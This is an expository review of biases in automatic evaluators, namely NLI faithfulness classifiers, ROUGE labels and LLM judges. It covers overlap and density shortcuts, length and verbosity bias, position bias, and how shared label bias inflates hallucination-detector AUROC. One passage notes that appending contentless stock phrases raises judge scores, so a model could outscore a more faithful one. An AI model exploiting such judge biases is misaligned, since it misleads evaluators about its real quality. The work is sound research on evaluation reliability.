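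### From sentence pairs to faithfulness scores

A classifier that takes shortcuts on sentence pairs could still score summaries well if those shortcuts rarely affected its scores there. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, looked for signs that they do. They took summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles written by 16 systems and compared human ratings with the scores of two trained models: FactCC, which classifies whether an article entails a summary, and DAE, which checks the grammatical relations between words one by one. They also computed each summary's "density", the average length of the passages it copies from the article.

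Copying is a reasonable clue to faithfulness because copied sentences are usually faithful, but it cannot separate a faithful paraphrase from an unfaithful one. FactCC's scores correlated more strongly with density, a measure of copying, than with the human ratings (0.59 versus 0.36). The same was true of DAE (0.76 versus 0.38). These correlations alone are weak evidence that the metrics rely on copying, since human ratings contain noise and density does not.

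The rankings are stronger evidence of bias. Durmus and colleagues found that, given two summarization systems, density picked the one that people rated more faithful 81.0% of the time, DAE 80.4% and FactCC 78.9%. Among systems that wrote faithful summaries mostly in their own words, these figures fell to 40.5% for density, 38.3% for FactCC and 37.9% for DAE. A judge that was only noisy would be right about half the time, so the lower figures suggest a bias that reverses rankings. However, the systems in this group were close in quality, and the human order may itself be uncertain.

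Durmus and colleagues also tested perplexity and length, but mostly against judges of conversation. On one set of dialogues, a simple combination of the two matched human ratings better than any of the trained judges did. Those ratings measured the general quality of a reply, so they provide little evidence about whether length or perplexity distorts judgements of truth. In a more relevant test, people rated whether replies agreed with a Wikipedia passage, and simple word overlap matched their ratings better than trained judges did. One of those judges, an NLI classifier, had a correlation of 0.37 with the human ratings and 0.51 with density.

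*FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) divided a set of human-labelled summaries into five groups by how much they overlapped with their articles. In a group with very high overlap, a classifier trained on the FactCC data did little better than chance, mostly because it accepted unfaithful summaries that copied heavily. A judge can therefore do well on a mixed collection and still be almost useless on summaries where the amount of copying doesn't indicate faithfulness.

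Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, found the same kind of failure in INFUSE, a more elaborate method described below. INFUSE gave some unfaithful sentences entailment scores close to 1. They read a sample of these sentences and found that most shared nearly all their words with the source, differing only in a few words or in word order. They did not report how often this happened, but the errors closely resemble the sentence pairs in HANS.

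Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested a wider range of judges, including GPT-4o-mini. They trained a small classifier on surface features such as word overlap to predict whether people would call a summary faithful. They labelled a summary easy if the classifier was right and confident, and hard if it was wrong and its confidence was not very low. Every judge did worse on the hard summaries. As with the hard NLI items, some of these summaries may also have contained subtler errors, so the drop is not an exact measure of reliance on shortcuts.

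In a more direct test, Ramprasad and Wallace appended phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries and scored them again. For the NLI judge and three specialized judges, this typically added 0.1 to 0.15 to a score between 0 and 1, about as much as correcting a real factual error did. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, adding a line about the document raised the score of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. The gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller ones. A model that habitually ends its summaries with stock phrases could therefore score higher than a more faithful one.

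When Ramprasad and Wallace added a random sentence copied from the source to an unfaithful summary, the same judges gave it a higher score. This is partly reasonable, because the share of supported statements rises, but the gain was often as large as the gain from fixing the error. Some judges also penalized harmless rewordings that used a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". This resembles the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI, although these judges were trained on different data.

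GPT-4o-mini was the most robust. Stock phrases barely changed its score, and it consistently scored corrected summaries above the originals. But it tended to rely on its own knowledge when a source contradicted that knowledge, which is similar to the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found. Replacing an NLI classifier with a prompted judge may therefore replace one kind of shortcut with another.

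### How far better methods help

Part of the problem is that the texts are too long. The average premise has 22 words in MultiNLI and 546 in the FactCC test set. SummaC, a method for applying NLI classifiers to summaries, avoids this by comparing each summary sentence with each document sentence and keeping the highest entailment score. INFUSE starts with the best-matching document sentence and adds others until the classifier's probability for "neutral" stops falling. One version of INFUSE also splits long summary sentences into shorter ones.

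Zhang and colleagues compared how well these methods separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in seven collections, measured by AUROC. The average was 0.59 when the classifier received the whole document, 0.64 for the simpler version of SummaC and 0.66 for INFUSE. Compared with using the whole document, SummaC raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.75 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.70 on very short BBC summaries that combine facts from several sentences, presumably because no single sentence supports such a summary. Shortening the premise also doesn't remove the overlap shortcut. Choosing the sentence with the highest entailment score may even favour the one that shares the most words with the claim.

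Training data closer to the task helps more. Utama and colleagues trained a language model to insert wrong information into human-written summary sentences. For example, it changed "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into a claim that many of the children face those charges. Adding 100,000 of these true and false summaries to MultiNLI raised a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, from 57.9% to 83.5% on the FactCC test set. On SummEval, another set of human-labelled summaries, it rose from 48.8% to 65.2%, which is still weak because guessing scores 50%.

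Utama and colleagues designed their false summaries to look like the true ones, so that a classifier could not tell them apart by style, but they only partly succeeded. A classifier that saw no source document still labeled 69% of the Falsesum examples correctly, compared with 82% for the FactCC training data and about 50% for guessing on either set. Much of the improvement seems to come from the realistic errors. Leaving out one kind, errors that wrongly recombine information from the source, lowered the average score over four benchmarks by 5.0 points. Breaking up the matched pairs of true and false summaries, which should make stylistic clues more useful, lowered it by 1.1.

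Other methods target a known shortcut. Durmus and colleagues added a second output to their classifier to predict density, then adjusted the classifier's internal representation to make this prediction fail. Román Jaimes trained on the edited pairs described earlier. Training on those pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI items from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in fresh samples of the original data kept it at 88.4%, with the same gain on the edited pairs.

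| Change | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare single sentences instead of whole documents (SummaC, tested by Zhang and colleagues) | Average AUROC on seven collections of summaries | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Check a document sentence by sentence (Utama and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy on the FactCC test set | 57.4% | 72.1% |
| Add Falsesum examples to MultiNLI (Utama and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy on the FactCC test set | 57.9% | 83.5% |
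| Train against the use of density (Durmus and colleagues) | Correct rankings among faithful systems that paraphrase | 27.7% | 59.2% |
| Train on edited premises (Román Jaimes) | Pairs with both members right | 63.5% | 81.0% |

These gains are large, but each method removes only the clues its designers thought of. Deleting the easy items from a dataset can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all the contradictions containing "no" would make the word a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. They suggest balancing such clues across the labels instead, as the edited pairs do.

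### Do the same shortcuts distort semantic entropy?

Most of the evidence above concerns summaries, where the judge checks only whether the source supports a statement. Semantic entropy normally requires two answers to entail each other. How much the shortcuts distort its scores can only be inferred here from how the classifiers behave on other tasks, but some shortcuts should raise the scores and others should lower them.

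A classifier that relies on clues in the hypothesis would tend to separate answers that mean the same thing. Two answers are grouped together only if the classifier judges that each entails the other, so each serves as the hypothesis once. If the classifier has learned that long hypotheses are usually neutral, it may put a wordy correct answer in a group of its own, which raises the entropy. The effect is probably smaller for classifiers trained on MultiNLI, where length is a weaker clue than in SNLI.

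Word overlap would instead make the detector miss real disagreements. Suppose a model answers a question about a football match with "Germany beat Brazil" in some samples and "Brazil beat Germany" in others. Each answer contains all the words of the other, so a classifier that follows the overlap rule will accept the entailment both ways and merge them. Requiring entailment in both directions doesn't prevent this error.

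Checking entailment in both directions gives some protection against attestation bias. A prompted judge might wrongly accept that "The capital is Sydney" entails "The capital is Canberra" because the second statement is a familiar fact. It has no such reason to accept the reverse, because the Sydney statement is false, so the two answers are not treated as equivalent. SelfCheckGPT lacks this safeguard because it checks only whether each sample supports the sentence under test. A judge with this bias could find support for a well-known claim in samples that never mention it.

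Negation could also bias the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, which discards the "neutral" score. If no sample mentions whether a scientist married, a classifier that associates "never" with contradiction could make the sentence "She never married" look like a hallucination.

Some studies have measured how well automatic grouping matches human judgement overall. Kuhn and colleagues found that their classifier was right about 93% to 96% of the time on short answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used another set of questions to compare a human rater's whole groupings with those of an NLI classifier, a prompted language model and a method based on embeddings. The three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, and none was best on every measure. Errors are therefore common enough to matter,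 but these figures do not separate errors due to artifacts from other kinds.

Critics of NLI grouping have mostly objected to the strict rule that separated the two correct BSkyB dates. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes averaging the similarity of the answers' embeddings instead. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to which planet is third from the sun. Three name Earth, two name Saturn and one names Mars, so there should be three groups. An NLI classifier produced five, which raises the semantic entropy from 1.01 to 1.56 nats if each answer counts equally.

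The classifier separated "I think it could be Earth" from "It is Earth". The first does not strictly entail the second, so even a classifier free of artifacts might separate them. The classifier also did not match "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" with "The answer is Saturn". Abdaljalil and colleagues explain that the shorter answer does not mention Earth. A learned bias against the word "not" could have had the same effect, and one example is not enough to tell which was responsible.

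Grouping answers by embeddings instead of entailment reportedly improves AUROC by up to 9.3% over semantic entropy. However, the correctness labels also come from embeddings. An answer counts as correct only if its similarity to the reference answer exceeds 0.95, the same threshold used for grouping. If embeddings exaggerate the difference between a short answer and a wordy one, the error will affect both the detector and the labels, which could account for some of the reported gain. Human labels for the same answers would show how much of the gain is real.

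## Does answer length reveal false answers, or does it bias the scoring?

A simple word count sometimes predicts hallucinations as well as a purpose-built detector does. Models may write more when they are wrong, which would make length a real clue. Alternatively, the correctness labels may mark too many long answers wrong, which would make any detector that rates long answers as risky look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues call this second possibility a mutual bias, because the detector and the labels share it.

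### How a shared bias changes a detector's score

Suppose a model gives four correct and four wrong answers, and half of each group are short. Length carries no information about truth, so a detector that rates long answers as riskier has an AUROC of 0.50. Suppose the judge then marks the two long correct answers as wrong. Two answers are now labeled correct, both short, and six are labeled wrong, four of them long. Pairing each answer labeled wrong with each one labeled correct gives 12 pairs. The detector rates the answer labeled wrong as riskier in eight pairs and ties in the other four. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC rises to 10/12, or 0.83.

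The same labels make a perfect detector look worse. It still ranks eight pairs correctly, but each of the other four contains two correct answers, one of them mislabeled, so it gets about half of those right by chance. Its AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.83, the same as the word count's.

| How the judge labels the eight answers | AUROC of the length detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
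| Correctly | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rejects the two long correct answers | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Rejects the two short correct answers | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Rejects two correct answers at random (average) | 0.50 | 0.83 |

When the errors are random, the perfect detector scores lower than it should but stays well ahead. The proof by Santilli and colleagues also gives the size of the drop. Let a be the share of accepted answers that are truly correct, and b the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, both among the truly correct answers and among the truly wrong ones, their result simplifies to:

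measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The factor a + b − 1 depends only on the judge, so if a + b is greater than 1, it shrinks every detector's lead over chance by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. For the judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law*, a is 0.986 and b is 0.715. If a judge with those values made its errors at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.71, and one with 0.70 would score 0.64.

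No such common factor exists when the errors are related to the scores. A detector's AUROC will be too high if the judge tends to wrongly accept answers the detector rates as safe, and too low if the judge tends to wrongly accept those rated as risky. Some feature of the question or the answer has to affect both the errors and the scores. Besides length, Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words, which could make a model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

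### Why word-overlap labels reward length detectors

Many studies of hallucination detection have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and studies often count an answer as correct if F1 is at least 0.3.

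*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how scoring by word overlap fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, one model replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the publication date, 1813. The reference answer was just "1813", so recall is 1 but precision is 1/12. That makes F1 0.15, and the answer counts as a hallucination. Another model said that a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

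When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). Any correct answer of six or more words therefore fails, as the long correct answers do in the made-up example.

Some detectors penalize length too. A common one uses the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens has 0.12. The longer answer looks much riskier even though each token was equally probable.

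Santilli and colleagues had models with about 7 billion parameters answer questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with the detectors when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from model judges.

The two methods that agreed best with human ratings, with four raters per answer, were a prompted Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall came next. It does not depend on answer length, but a reply that lists several guesses would count as correct as long as one of them is right.

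Neither model judge's scores showed a visible link with answer length. However, this check used only answers on which all four raters agreed, so it is weaker evidence about borderline answers, where a preference for short or long text could more easily affect the verdict.

### What happened when a model judge replaced ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The differences were largest for Mistral on NQ-Open when the prompt included no example answers, and the table shows AUROC for that case. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions those representations spread over.

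| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every other detector. Semantic entropy came last of these five with ROUGE labels but first with the judge's labels. The researchers had themselves adapted eRank as a hallucination detector, and they say ROUGE made it look more promising than it was.

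The paper's headline figure for perplexity is a 45.9% drop, calculated by dividing the decrease of 0.268 by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, which is still large.

Random labelling errors could not have produced this pattern. ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers to these questions and GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four in five of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted. If GPT-4o-mini was right and ROUGE's errors were unrelated to perplexity, perplexity's AUROC would have fallen from 0.584 under GPT-4o-mini's labels to 0.56 or lower under ROUGE's, but it rose to 0.852.

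Answer length likely explains the drops, since several detectors' scores correlate strongly with it. The correlation for Eigenscore was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and for eRank it was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy had weaker correlations of 0.44 and 0.63, which fits its smaller drop.

Perplexity is harder to explain because its correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so Mistral's longer answers tended to be scored as less likely to be false. Labels that mark long answers as false should therefore have lowered perplexity's AUROC for Mistral. No AUROC value in the paper is below 0.5, so the researchers may have scored each detector in whichever direction worked better. If so, a detector that ranked Mistral's answers backwards under ROUGE labels would still have received a high score.

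To test the effect of length more directly, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words without changing any facts. On NQ-Open, AUROC measured with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.843 to 0.919. Since the answers were as true as before, the improvement must come from the scoring. The researchers did not run the same test with GPT-4o-mini's labels, so the result shows a fault in ROUGE but leaves open whether the model judge shares it.

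More sophisticated automatic measures did not solve the problem. The researchers also compared BERTScore, which uses embeddings, and SummaC, which uses NLI, with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. When the prompt contained no example answers, both were worse than ROUGE at separating the answers GPT-4o-mini accepted from those it rejected.

These comparisons treat GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as the truth, with limited human evidence to support them. Three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The judge's agreement with them was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE. But the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures do not show how often either is right on ordinary answers. The sample must also have included some answers on which they agreed, because both methods caught 95.7% of the hallucinations. The raters agreed with 73.6% of the judge's hallucination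 labels. If the remaining quarter were mostly long answers, the judge would have a milder form of ROUGE's bias, but the paper does not break them down by length.

### Why the two studies disagree about length

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length ranked last among the detectors they compared when model judges supplied the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* found that it was still competitive with far more complex detectors. The two studies shared three datasets and one model but differed in several ways that affect answer length.

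| | Santilli and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Answer in one brief but complete sentence | Answer as briefly as possible |
| SQuAD questions | With the source passage | Without the source passage |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore | GPT-4o-mini |
| Length measures | Tokens or characters in the answer | Length of the answer, and the mean and spread of length over ten samples |

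Whether length helps identify false answers probably depends a lot on how the model was told to answer. If every answer is one full sentence, length depends mainly on the wording and the names involved. If the model tries to answer in a word or two, a longer reply may mean that it has started to hedge, explain or refuse.

*The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, which could help a detector based on answer length because a refusal usually takes a full sentence. When the prompt included five example answers, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. On those questions, a detector could do fairly well just by recognizing refusals.

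Refusals cannot be the whole explanation. With the same kind of prompt, Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and these refusals made up about 1% of its supposed hallucinations. Answer length still had an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.765 for semantic entropy. Length therefore seems to be a real clue to false answers for Mistral on these questions, unless GPT-4o-mini was biased against long answers.

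The choice of length measure explains more of the disagreement. With example answers in the prompt and labels from GPT-4o-mini, the average AUROCs over three datasets were:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of length over ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

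For Llama, the length of a single answer ranked eighth of nine detectors, close to what Santilli and colleagues found. The spread of lengths across samples did much better, but it is a crude consistency check. If some samples are one word long and others are a paragraph, the model is probably answering in different ways. The spread's success is therefore weak evidence that long answers are more often wrong.

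Whether a detector is "last" or "competitive" also depends on which other detectors it is compared with. A score of about 0.65 could rank last among good detectors but in the middle of a weaker group. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to give both instructions to the same models and have people label the answers.

### Do longer answers contain more errors?

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. They split each biography into single facts, and a model judge checked each fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google results. At about 100 words, the judge found support for 94.5% of the facts. This fell to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

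*The Illusion of Progress* suggests that one mistake leads to others, making the answer longer and less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found little support for this in GPT-4o's biographies. After an error, the next fact was slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no clear effect beyond that. When they changed a fact in the opening sentence, such as a birth date, and had the model continue, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% compared with 90.8%).

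Running out of well-known facts explained the results better. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, with 400 words split between two. Covering two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, plausibly because the model starts with what it knows best and becomes less accurate when it has to find more to say about the same subject.

The judge may account for some of the decline. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 89.3% of 786 facts, so its error rate is larger than the four-point fall in accuracy. These errors could cause the fall only if they are more common in longer biographies. That could happen because longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts, and a judge that cannot find a source for a fact will mark it as wrong even if it is true. Human ratings broken down by length would show how much this matters.

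Length also matters when a single label covers a whole answer. Suppose 95% of a model's claims are correct and its errors are independent. An answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. If one error is enough to label the whole answer a hallucination, longer answers will fail more often even though the model is no less accurate per claim. A detector based on length would help predict that label, but it could not show which claim was false.

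Because length and truth are related, a detector can correlate with length without relying on it. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) examined this for a detector that measures a model's confidence, meaning how strongly it favours one choice for the first meaningful token of its answer. The paper used a partial correlation, which removes the parts of confidence and length that correctness can predict and then correlates what is left. For example, if correctness has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and −0.3 with length, correctness alone would produce a correlation of −0.15 between confidence and length. If the measured correlation were also −0.15, the partial correlation would be zero.

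The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity, the correlation between confidence and length was −0.13 to −0.16 before controlling for correctness and −0.02 to −0.04 after. On TriviaQA, it went from −0.23 to −0.18 for Llama and from −0.25 to −0.17 for Mistral. So correctness explains most of the correlation on PopQA but much less of it on TriviaQA.

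A model judge, Qwen2.5-14B, labeled these answers as correct or incorrect. If its labels depend partly on length, controlling for them could also remove some of the length effect that the test is meant to find. A partial correlation can therefore show that a detector depends on length beyond what the labels explain, but it cannot show that the labels are free of length bias.

### Do model judges prefer longer answers?

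Work since Zheng and colleagues named verbosity bias suggests that judges respond more to added information than to length itself. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare different versions of its own answers. An answer pasted three times lost more often than it won. The win rate also fell when the prompt asked for concise answers or for long ones full of loosely related detail. It rose when the prompt asked for thorough answers, and a prompt requesting detailed, relevant and logical answers raised it from 50% to 70% against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

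Preferring a fuller answer is often reasonable when judging which answer is better, but it is a problem when judging which is true, because extra details can be wrong. Given Zhao and colleagues' results, a prompt that wins comparisons by asking for more detail might also lower the share of facts that are correct, but Hu and colleagues did not measure this.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length. It adjusts win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then removes the contribution of length and averages the adjusted preferences to get a new win rate.

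For example, suppose the regression gives an answer 0.25 for the model and instruction, and 0.60 for being longer than the baseline's answer. The total score of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance falls to 56%.

This adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98, which is good evidence that it brings the benchmark closer to human preferences. But a regression cannot separate the effect of length on the judge from the effect of useful information that came with it, so the adjustment may also remove credit that a fuller answer deserved. Applying it to hallucination rates would be riskier still, because if a model makes more errors by writing more, the adjustment would hide some of them.

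Recent measurements of verbosity bias seem to contradict each other. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik instead gave judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts, and scored each judge from −1 (always preferred the shorter version) to +1 (always preferred the longer one). Five judges appear in both studies.

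| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the padded version (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

These judges are the same models in both studies, so differences between judges cannot explain the disagreement. The two studies measure different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. A judge may decide most of those pairs on quality, and a preference for long answers to some questions could cancel out a preference for short answers to others. Soumik's pairs have nearly the same content, so even a slight preference for length can decide the result. Verbosity bias may therefore matter most when two answers are almost equally good.

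The correlations are also smaller than chance would usually produce. With the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons, two unrelated quantities would often show a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which may explain the small correlations. If they pooled the results without also reversing the length difference, any preference for longer answers would cancel out. This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the results as proof that the bias is gone. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalizing from a single set of judging instructions.

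Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the effect of adding one fixed, harmless string of text. Verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Using the same text every time isolates the effect of padding well, but it cannot show how judges respond to the more natural elaboration models usually write.

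Soumik also tested whether judges could recognize when a longer answer was better. Given a full answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, the five judges chose the full one 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that simply preferred longer answers would also do well on this test, so the result is informative mainly for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which did not favour padding.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), AI judges rated how verbose models were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count. Human ratings had a correlation of only 0.44, so the judges seem to rely more on length than people do when rating verbosity. But the judges' ratings of how responsive the answers were had correlations of at most 0.16 with length or formatting. A judge's sensitivity to length can therefore vary greatly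 with what it is rating, so the high correlation for verbosity doesn't show a similar bias in other ratings.

### What this means for truthfulness labels

Most of this evidence is about which answer a judge prefers, and less of it is about truth. Santilli and colleagues saw no effect of length in short answers, and the stock phrases that raised other judges' faithfulness scores barely changed the scores GPT-4o-mini gave. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected correct answers that lacked detail, the opposite of ROUGE's error. Labels with that bias would make a length detector look worse than it is, as in the made-up example where its AUROC fell to 0.17.

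Comparing answers of similar length helps separate these possibilities. Hu and colleagues do this for preference judging by matching each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. Researchers could test hallucination detectors the same way, by pairing each wrong answer only with correct answers of about the same length.

In the made-up example where the judge rejects the two long correct answers, comparing only the short answers gives the length detector an AUROC of 0.50 and the perfect detector 1, as it should. The long answers can't be compared this way because the judge rejected all four. It would be worth having a person read them, since the labels alone can't show whether the model got every long answer wrong or the judge rejected some correct ones.

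## Does the order of answers change the verdict, and what does a judge's agreement prove?

When a judge compares two answers, their order alone can decide which one it picks. Researchers test for this position bias by showing the judge the same pair twice, swapping the order the second time.

Suppose a judge must choose between the right answer about sotorasib's target, KRAS G12C, and a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The swap test, which has the judge choose again with the answers in reverse order, has four possible outcomes.

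| Choice when G12C comes first | Choice when G12D comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G12C | G12C | Consistent and right |
| G12D | G12D | Consistent and wrong |
| G12C | G12D | Flip: the judge picked the first answer both times |
| G12D | G12C | Flip: the judge picked the second answer both times |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice changes when the answers are swapped, but it does not show which position the judge favours. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and flips on 20, and that it picks whichever answer comes first in all 20. The first position then gets all 40 verdicts on those pairs and 80 of the 160 on the rest, or 60% overall. If the judge favoured the first position in 10 of the flipped pairs and the second in the other 10, the first would get 50%.

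A one-sided bias can decide a comparison between models. If this judge always saw model A's answers first, A would beat an equally good model by 60% to 40%.

Some verdicts can change even without a swap, so a careful test also repeats the original order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) did this with four small open models. Repeating the order changed none of each model's 100 verdicts, while swapping it changed between 19 and 47. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two other judges sometimes changed their verdicts between identical runs, even with the randomness setting at zero.

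The flip rate also depends on how researchers read the verdict. Some programs save time by checking only which verdict has the highest probability of being the judge's first word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have begun with a verdict. Taking a verdict from the first-word probabilities anyway gave a flip rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten test conditions, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

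### Why close answers flip more often

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with Soumik's later paper, studied position bias using more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges. The answers came from about 40 models and covered MT-Bench, the set of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and DevBench, a set of software development tasks.

Most of the judges gave stable verdicts when the answers were repeated in the same order. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on repeated MT-Bench comparisons, yet it chose the same answer in both orders only 76% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 82% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku 57%.

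In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first answer. Shi and colleagues found no such general rule. GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second answer on both, and so strongly on DevBench that it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 23% of pairs.

They also found that judges flip more often when the two answers are close in quality. This makes sense, because a small preference for one position can outweigh a small difference in quality but not a large one. But part of the result comes from how they measure quality. They calculate a win rate from the judges' own verdicts, count each flip as half a win for both models, and treat a rate near 50% as a sign of similar quality. A high flip rate therefore makes the answers look closer in quality. If half the pairs flip, for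 example, the win rate has to fall between 25% and 75%, however different the answers are.

The finding fits a small test in which *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared a Flash model with a weaker Flash-Lite model. The same model won all ten runs in either order, with both judges. When one model is clearly better, position bias may change individual verdicts without changing the winner.

### How much newer judges flip

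Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench has 350 answer pairs labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

They measured position bias on MT-Bench as how far one position's share of wins was from 0.5. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows eight of the 17 judges that they also tested for flips and repeatability. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, where 1 means repeated runs always agree.

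| Judge | Position bias on MT-Bench | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench | Repeatability on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
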